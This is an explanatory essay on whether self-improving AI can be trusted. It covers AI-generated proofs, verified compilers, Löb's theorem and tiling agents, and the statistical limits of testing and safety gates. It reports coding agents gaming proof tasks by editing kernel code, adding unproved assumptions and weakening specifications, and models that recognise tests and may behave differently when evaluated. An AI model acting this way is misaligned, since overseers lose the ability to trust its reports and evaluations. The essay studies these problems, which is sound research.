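The 20 person-years for seL4 are no longer a good guide to how much work such a proof takes. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the change to late 2025, when AI agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools to automatically prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

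The change is clearest in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had completed a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

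For software, the best comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify the xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof also covers features that the original seL4 proof left out, such as several processors running at once, the start-up code and sudden power failures. It applies directly to the compiled machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

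The agents also made the proof much easier to keep up to date. Every change to the source code alters the machine code, sometimes in many places, but each time an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. This suggests that routine proof repair could keep pace with a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, at least if its harness were as well specified as a kernel. The changes were mostly bug fixes, though, so they don't show that an agent could handle a redesign as quickly.

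People still had to decide much of what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. Agents were good at proving a clear specification but poor at finding the right abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents at first reasoned about individual bytes on the disk, and their specifications became too long to use. The researchers had to make the agents introduce concepts such as files and directories. Several times an agent spent days adding theorems without getting closer to its goal, and the researchers discarded the work and restarted with more precise instructions.

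Agents also tried to make the task easier in ways that would have defeated its purpose. One agent could not prove a file-system function correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. It changed the kernel's code in one attempt and added an unproved assumption in another. An automatic report listing every assumption behind the main theorem exposed the added one. Early in the project, agents would also weaken a function's specification to make its proof easier. This became less of a problem once specifications and proofs were in separate files and the agents knew which files to leave alone.

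A proof checker can't catch every failure of this kind, because a theorem can be true but useless. One theorem was supposed to show that the file system survives crashes, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the damage a crash might do. A long design document mentioned the flaw, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

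The final theorems have limits too. In the main example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output. The proof also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. Just stating the general theorem about the kernel takes 6,660 lines of definitions, about as many as the kernel itself has, plus outside components such as a model of the processor. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust that model, and the researchers found a bug in it.

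Fermat's Last Theorem needs far less of this work because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. AI has made proofs much easier to write once people have settled the statement, but it has helped less with choosing the statement or noticing that it is wrong. In a self-improvement loop, the specification has to be part of the trusted core, because a system that could edit its specification could get a valid proof for almost any change.

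### A compiler that improves itself

Compilers, which translate programs from one language into another, have an unusually clear specification. The translated program must behave like the original. AI can help prove this too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes one large proof that an AI system generated under a user's guidance.

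The 2026 essay *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. A compiler is a program, so it can translate its own source code and produce a faster version of itself. If a proof shows that the original compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it translates, then it also preserves its own, so the same proof covers the new version and every version produced after it. The verified compiler CakeML can already compile itself. The better-known CompCert can't, because it translates C but is written in another language.

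The simplest form of this loop stops improving the compiler after one round if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The new version behaves like the old one, only faster, so it translates the same source code into an identical copy of itself. Further progress requires either new source code, which needs a new proof, or a compiler that searches for better translations and gets further when it runs faster. The essay's challenge includes such a search, run on many processors at once, because engineers already improve the software behind AI training by exploring large numbers of alternatives.

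A search requires a specification that permits many different translations, and this freedom can be dangerous. If an email server may list messages in any order, it could choose an order that reveals something about another user's inbox and still meet its specification. Even a server that always returns the same list might leak the same secret through the time it takes to answer. A compiler that serves many customers could reveal one customer's code through the choices it makes when translating another's. The essay suggests defining a set of fixed behaviours, each of them safe, and letting the system choose one, so that its choice can't depend on secrets it encounters later.

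This approach could help AI development, since compilers produce the code that trains and runs neural networks. A verified compiler could make that code faster without changing what it computes. But the guarantee carries over from one version to the next only because every version has to do the same job. A more capable AI model is useful because it gives different answers from its predecessor, so a proof that behaviour stays the same can't show that the new answers are safe.

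## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

In the arrangements described so far, people or a separate program judged each change. A system that improved itself for many generations without human help would have to judge the changes itself. Its successors would reason much as it does, so judging them would partly mean judging its own reasoning. Mathematical logic limits how far any reasoner can show that its own reasoning is trustworthy, and a system that acts only on what it can prove can reach that limit the first time it rewrites itself.

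### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the classic design for a system that evaluates changes to itself. The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine's own future.

The searcher works from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, the code the machine started with, what the designers know about its surroundings, and the rewards and costs of its actions. They also define the machine's utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

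1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite, a program that may replace any of the machine's software, including the searcher.
2. It builds a proof line by line. It can add only axioms, valid consequences of earlier lines, and observed facts about the machine's own memory, so it can't produce an invalid proof.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line is a target theorem, which states that running the rewrite at a given moment leads to higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
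4. If it is, and the moment hasn't passed, the machine runs the rewrite.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine accepts is "globally optimal" in the sense that switching now is better than continuing to search. That comparison already takes into account any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. The theorem doesn't show that the new program is the best one possible, and its guarantee depends on the axioms being true. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. A machine with a false axiom about its surroundings might prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

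Some target theorems could be easy to prove. To double the speed of part of the searcher, for instance, the machine only has to prove that the gain outweighs the short time the rewrite takes. But it has to skip any improvement whose value it can't prove within its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such improvements either. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests otherwise, since it more than doubled its score on SWE-bench with changes that nobody had proved useful.

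The Gödel machine has stayed a design mainly because nobody has accurate axioms for a setting as complicated as an office or a software company, and because the proof search is extremely slow. The search divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls exponentially with length. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10^20, so the search can take about 10^20 times as long as that program alone. At a billion steps per second, this is more than 3,000 years for each step the program needs. Schmidhuber's guarantee that the search has an "optimal order" of speed excludes this factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

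Some difficulties would remain even with a faster search. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects. If the new software will also act on proofs, the machine has to prove something about proofs that nobody has written yet.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

People sometimes approve a machine without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could conclude from how it searched through possible games that it was trying to win and was good at it. In Vingean reflection, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, an agent reasons in this abstract way about its own successors.

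MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's review of the problem. They argued that a useful model must let an agent approve a successor whose actions it can't predict. The standard model of rational choice doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the agent can work out the expected result of every option, including a smarter successor's actions. They therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, which can establish general facts about a successor from its code. They thought it unlikely that real agents would act on proofs alone, but considered such agents the best model available.

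### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Let φ be any statement in its language. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a proof system as unable to trust itself about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

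The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction in T, T proves φ.

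Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in a 2013 draft for MIRI. They studied tiling agents, which build successors of the same design, so that the design repeats like a tile on a floor. A simplified version of their argument goes like this:

1. The present version, A, takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, which is faster or cleverer but follows the same rule and uses the same T. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that it is safe.
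3. A can't predict what B will do. But by examining B's code, A can prove that B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
4. A needs to conclude that B's actions really are safe. To do so, it has to prove in T, for every action B might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T also proves that the action is safe.
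6. A would therefore have to prove that every action open to B is safe, including actions B would never choose. Some of those are dangerous, so T can't prove this unless it proves falsehoods, and A can't approve B by this route.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It blocks even a successor that is an exact copy of A. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats staying unchanged as a choice of successor like any other, so in its model A can't use this argument to justify leaving its own code alone either.

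Someone outside the system who believes that everything T proves is true can follow steps 1 to 4 and approve B, because they are assuming something about T that A can't derive within T. A verified compiler avoids the obstacle in another way. The proof shows directly that the new version behaves like the old one, so nobody has to trust proofs that the new version will write.

The difficulty also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. Their rules include some that seem harmless, such as the rule that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper offers two modified logics that avoid the problem.

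### Trusting only a weaker successor

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of systems starting with T0, which is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 contains everything in T0 and adds the principle that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can approve a successor using T6, because T7 includes the principle that whatever T6 proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no system needs to include that principle about itself.

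The successor can then approve an agent using T5, but not one using T6 or T7. Each version may be better at its job than the last, but it can approve fewer successors. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't use the argument again.

Fallenstein and Soares find this ladder unsatisfactory, though it would be enough for a process with a known maximum number of rewrites. Designers could start at T1,000,000, and a loop that made six versions a day would take more than 450 years to use up the ladder. The designers would have to believe that all million systems prove only true things, but someone who already trusts ZFC could accept that fairly easily. The ladder does not meet the original goal of a system that could go on improving indefinitely without becoming less able to judge its successors.

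### The procrastination paradox

Adding the missing principle to T, as an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, would make T inconsistent. The axiom implies that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 equals 1. Since T also proves that 0 doesn't equal 1, T can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, and so that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system like T that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that a harmful rewrite is safe.

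The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how this kind of self-trust could affect an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

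An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete this argument because it can't assume that its later proofs are true, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle also protects ZFC from the paradox, and that any fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The argument needs an endless chain of agents, as one commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out. If the chain has a last member, that agent has nobody to pass the task to, so it presses the button. Real machines have finite lives, but a deadline only blocks this particular bad decision. A proof system that contains the self-trust axiom is inconsistent with or without a deadline.

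### Trust that doesn't run out

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising repair, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements and in which each system trusts the next. Because the numbering goes up, an agent can justify any number of rewrites. But each system trusts the next only about certain claims, such as "at every future time, the AI hasn't yet destroyed the world", which a computer could in principle check for any particular time. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because no finite check can refute it. This restriction blocks the procrastination argument. To express an agent's overall goal in the permitted form, they assume a computable environment and give later rewards less and less weight.

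The 2013 draft contained two similar constructions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes both as endless chains in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed level. The better known is parametric polymorphism. Its axioms include a number, κ, whose value they don't give. Roughly, the agent proves that things will stay safe for κ steps, and trusts its successor's proofs for κ − 1 steps. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* stresses that such an agent never learns anything about κ, so it can always approve another agent like itself. But the design suits goals such as staying safe for a certain time better than goals with no deadline.

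*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that these results mostly apply to satisficers, agents that accept any action they can prove good enough. An agent that looks for the best action also has to compare the other actions that it and its successors might take, which is much harder.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests a simpler solution: letting the successor think but not act. The successor sends each proof to the original agent, which checks it and takes the action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean preventing it from rewriting the part that checks proofs and takes actions. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal for modern systems, arguing that if every self-modification carries a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. The proof checker then belongs to the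 trusted core. This works if people are willing to trust one proof system permanently, but the AI system can never improve its own standard of proof.

### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent might avoid the obstacle by being very confident in its successor instead of certain. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues made an early attempt at this, using probabilities in place of proofs. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the resulting system was still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

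Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made more progress in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a stock market in which a share pays one dollar if a statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The main requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. A trader could exploit any pattern of errors in the prices that a fast program could spot, so the market has to correct such errors in the long run. This also applies to statements about the market's own prices, so the inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

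*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes how the inductor also comes to trust its later self. If it assumes that its later self will give some statement a probability above 80%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 80%, with an error that shrinks the longer it runs. The cut-off has to be slightly blurred. Otherwise someone could write a statement meaning "the inductor's later probability for this statement is below 80%", and the later self would be wrong whichever side of the cut-off it chose.

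A proof system can't have this kind of trust in itself, but the inductor's trust has limits. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. The most important limit is that the inductor forms beliefs but takes no actions. An agent that lets a successor act has to trust the successor's choices as well as its judgement about which statements are true.

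In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to prove results about choices. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version given the chance.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at the start. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour. If only that behaviour affects the results, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. The researchers don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to rely on a later decision it can't foresee.

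In Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later. They prove that it won't prefer to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions. The agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't lead to further self-modification, so it doesn't cover recursive self-improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later set of notes, lets the agent misjudge its later choices. Any such error carries over in full to the final guarantee, so the agent has to learn to make the error vanish, and the notes don't show that it can.

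### Do systems that learn face the obstacle?

Most AI developers don't require the kind of proof that the Löbian obstacle rules out. Companies approve new models after tests and human review, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any new agent that works, so neither has to complete step 4 of the argument. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Proofs wouldn't necessarily be more reliable, because a proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, and its conclusion is no more certain than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

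Mathematicians also work without such self-certification. They rely on ZFC although it can't prove its own consistency, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a higher standard. Engineers who want proofs about software use a fixed checker that people trust. Even Schmidhuber has worked on systems that rely on evidence. He co-wrote Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, in which coding agents edit their own code and researchers estimate from results which agents are worth developing further. On this view, the obstacle would affect only a system that required proof, judged its own standard of proof, and did so indefinitely, and no company is known to be building one.

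Fallenstein and Soares accept that an agent reasoning only by formal logic is unrealistic, but argue that a self-improving system would probably use logic when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. This is more plausible now than it was in 2014 because AI agents have recently been used to write proofs about software, although people chose the checkers those agents work with. Fallenstein and Soares also argue that the problem doesn't depend on the details of formal proof, because the procrastination argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and a system based on probabilities had the same problem.

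Their model also isolates the question of how a learning system can trust judgements that its successor hasn't made yet, which such a system can't avoid. Wang and colleagues met a practical version of this question when they found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, which depends on what its descendants will do. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn from evidence how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification for this kind of system with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

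The objection seems right about Löb's theorem itself, which is unlikely to stop any AI system that companies are building today. The reply is right that switching from proof to evidence leaves the question of trust open, but research on tiling agents hasn't answered it either. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

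One commenter on Demski's research agenda, *Seeking collaborators*, would rather assume that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, and let everything below it become very powerful. Current self-improving agents mostly work this way, because people keep control of the evaluation. The developers of hyperagents suggest that a future system might edit its evaluation protocols too. Such a system would have to use its old way of judging changes to decide whether a new one was better.

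## How much evidence testing gives, and how each change weakens it

Developers who have no proof that a change is safe mostly rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each new agent on 10 coding tasks, and companies run far larger sets of tests before releasing a model. Such tests give only limited statistical evidence, even about a system that never changes.

### How many successes it takes

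Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and testers pick tasks at random from those it will meet in use. If the outcomes don't affect one another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show that p is below some limit r, testers need enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would rarely get through by luck. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

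When r is small, (1 − r)^n is almost equal to e^(−rn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, n has to be about 3/r.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they need about 47,000. Ten successes in a row show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The 95% means that a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular system meets the limit also depends on the evidence people had about it beforehand.

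The same rule applies to hours of operation. A much-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing a single system would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing can't establish such figures for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a thousand hours without failing. The observer should give it even odds of running for another thousand hours without failing, but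 only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

### What copies and earlier evidence can add

Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies would cut their 1.14 million years to 114, but thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Copies of an AI system are much cheaper, and a million of them could log 3 billion hours in about four months. Testers would still miss faults that appear only after a copy has run for longer than that, such as those caused by its memory filling up with notes from earlier tasks. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often makes a test take longer than the run itself.

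Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for everyone, and AI models trained on similar data may well share hard inputs too. A moderate amount of testing can't show whether versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions would probably run for 100 years without a shared failure, even though they fail together more than 300 times as often as independence predicts.

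Earlier evidence helps only if it is strong. An observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. A good record for the development process supports only modest confidence. If all n systems from a process have succeeded, an observer who began with no opinion should, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, the eleventh system still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

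AI companies use evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, based partly on experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, a record built on smaller models would be a poor guide to larger ones.

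Safety engineers have mostly responded by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 lists statistical testing as highly recommended for the most critical software, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

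### What a change does to old results

All these figures assume that the system stays the same. After a change, old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that engineers know the change did not affect the tested behaviour. A proof can sometimes establish this, as with a verified compiler. Without a proof, even a repair may have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time.

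If 100 successive versions each pass 300 trials without a failure, the 30,000 successes together show that the average failure rate across the versions is below 1 in 10,000. But people about to use the hundredth version need to know that version's failure rate, and its own 300 trials show only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Holding every version to the original standard of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials per version, or 180,000 trials a day for a loop that makes six versions a day.

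Engineers can avoid much of this work if they know which tasks a change affects. Suppose an edit affects only the 10% of tasks that use a certain tool. The earlier 30,000 trials still show that failures on the other tasks add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. Another 3,000 successes on the affected tasks show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those fail, which also adds less than 1 in 10,000. The new version's overall failure rate is then below 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two bounds has 95% confidence.

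Engineers can limit retesting to the tasks a change affects only if the system's parts are separate and interact in simple ways, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for systems that people need to validate. A tool in a Python harness may be separate enough. An update to a model's weights can affect any task, so engineers usually can't pick out a small share of the tasks and retest only those.

Later versions of a program are not always safer, even when each one fixes something. Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system show how quickly the returns from fixing faults diminish. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, that ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, reliability eventually stops improving because a repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

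### How risk adds up over many changes

The gate is also more likely to make a mistake over a long series of changes. If it has a 1% chance of accepting each harmful change, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 harmful proposals is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For 300 harmful proposals, it is 95%. Harmless proposals don't add to this risk, so it grows slowly if the system rarely proposes anything harmful. But a system that learns from its rejected proposals may get better at finding harmful changes that the gate misses, which would raise the error rate above 1%.

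To keep the risk of accepting any of 100 harmful proposals below 1%, the gate must accept at most about 1 harmful change in 10,000. By the 3/r rule, showing this takes about 30,000 trials on harmful changes with none accepted. Developers would first have to collect or build 30,000 changes they know to be harmful.

If the process has no planned end, no fixed error rate above zero is low enough, because harmful proposals keep coming and the gate will eventually accept one. Scrivens therefore requires the error rate to fall fast enough that its sum over all changes stays finite. Error rates that shrink with the square of the change's number (1%, 1/4%, 1/9% and so on) add up to at most about 1.6% however long the process runs, but rates of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on add up without limit. Scrivens also requires the system to keep improving, so the chances of accepting a good change must add up without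 limit.

Scrivens proved that a statistical gate, one that works like a trained classifier, can't usually meet both requirements. When good and harmful changes overlap in their features, its chances of accepting them obey this inequality:

chance of accepting a good change ≤ C × (chance of accepting a harmful change)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how much good and harmful changes overlap. If β = 3/4 and the chance of accepting a harmful change is 1/n² for the nth change, then the chance of accepting a good one is at most C/n^1.5. Over infinitely many changes, these chances add up to at most about 2.6 × C. With the overlap in Scrivens' main example, C is about 4.5, so on average the gate accepts fewer than 12 good changes in total, even if every proposal is good.

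The theorem covers error rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p, for some p greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), also have a finite sum and might let the best statistical gate meet both requirements. The basic version also assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same, which is doubtful for a system getting better at writing them. It concerns continuous adjustments to weights, so it doesn't directly apply to code edits.

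### A million proposals with a fixed risk budget

For a fixed number of changes, Scrivens gives an exact ceiling, and the figure of 87 good changes out of a million comes from it. The risk budget of 1 in that example means that the gate's error rates over the whole run may add up to 1. This is a generous budget. If every proposal were harmful, the gate would accept one of them on average, and the chance of at least one bad acceptance would again be about 63%. The ceiling for a statistical gate follows in four steps:

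1. Spread evenly over a million changes, the budget allows an error rate of one in a million.
2. The gate gives each change a score. The scores of harmful changes follow a bell curve, and those of good changes follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. This shift is the separation, here equal to 1.
3. To let through only one harmful change in a million, the gate has to set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average harmful score.
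4. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average good score, and only about 87 good changes in a million score that high.

The totals of 87 acceptances here and 500,000 for a sound verifier that can prove half of the good changes safe apply if every proposal is good. If only half were good, both totals would halve and their ratio would stay the same.

A longer run helps the statistical gate very little. With the same separation and budget, it can accept about 18 good changes out of a thousand, 87 out of a million and 290 out of a billion. The separation matters much more, as the same calculation shows for a million proposals:

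| Separation | Changes that a threshold halfway between the averages sorts correctly | Good changes accepted per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 52% | fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 69% | 87 |
| 2 | 84% | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 93% | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 99.4% | about 600,000 |

In Scrivens' example, the statistical gate accepts more good changes than the verifier at a separation of 5. The argument for verification therefore depends on how alike good and harmful changes look. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated robots. The changes tested were random adjustments to the weights of small neural networks, where little distinguishes good changes from bad ones. A reviewer who can read a code edit and see its purpose might do much better.

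### The systems on which the verifier has run

In Scrivens' main experiment, a network with 240 weights steered a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. The gates that used statistical classifiers did badly. One that was trained beforehand and not updated accepted 37% of harmful changes and 42% of good ones. Another, designed to retrain every 50 rounds, rejected every change after round 42.

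For the verifier, the estimated safe distance from a version already found safe was 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 changes it received, and none was harmful.

But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the standard ones. Standard changes move the weights by about 0.155, roughly 20 times the permitted distance, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. The 500 small changes were all within the permitted distance, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The experiment shows that the verifier can approve tiny changes quickly, in about 0.01 milliseconds each compared with 410 milliseconds for a full safety check, but not that it can tell good changes from harmful ones when the changes are of a useful size.

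When Scrivens chose changes that improved performance, the robot's score rose by about 3% before its controller neared the edge of the safe region. To go further, the method runs a full safety check on the new version and draws a new region around it. The method used ten regions in a row to improve a simulated robot arm whose controller had 496 weights, and it never accepted a harmful change.

The permitted distance shrinks to 0.00003 at 17,408 weights, the largest size for which the guarantee doesn't rest on an estimate. The guarantee also covers only a defined set of situations. For the steering robot, the full safety check used 100 fixed pairs of starting points and destinations.

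The largest trial adjusted about 1.26 million weights added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and Scrivens detected no safety violations with a simple check. A stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations the simpler one had missed. The safe distance was again an estimate at this size. Scrivens presents the trial as evidence that the distance calculation works at this scale, and doesn't claim that the safety check was adequate. For a general AI system, the check at the centre of each safe region is also a test on a sample.

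### Systems that recognise tests

The 3/r rule assumes that a system treats a test task as it would treat the same task in use. This is doubtful for the most capable AI models, which often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, published results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

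Even if a model suspects it is being tested, the trials still represent its real behaviour if it acts the same way without that suspicion, or if it suspects a test just as often in real use. But Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that models sometimes behave differently when they think they may be under evaluation. A test can then miss dangerous behaviour that would appear in use.

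In the worst case, a trial in which the model suspects a test shows nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 30,000 clean trials, only 1,200 count. By the 3/r rule, these show only that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 400 tasks when it suspects nothing, instead of fewer than 1 in 10,000. Restoring the original figure would take 750,000 trials. Even this assumes that testers can tell which trials raised no suspicion and that those trials are typical of real use, when they may instead be the ones that gave the model no opportunity to do anything wrong.

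The real effect lies somewhere between none and this worst case, and there is little evidence about where. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. An AI judge scored results from tools that read the model's internal states. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

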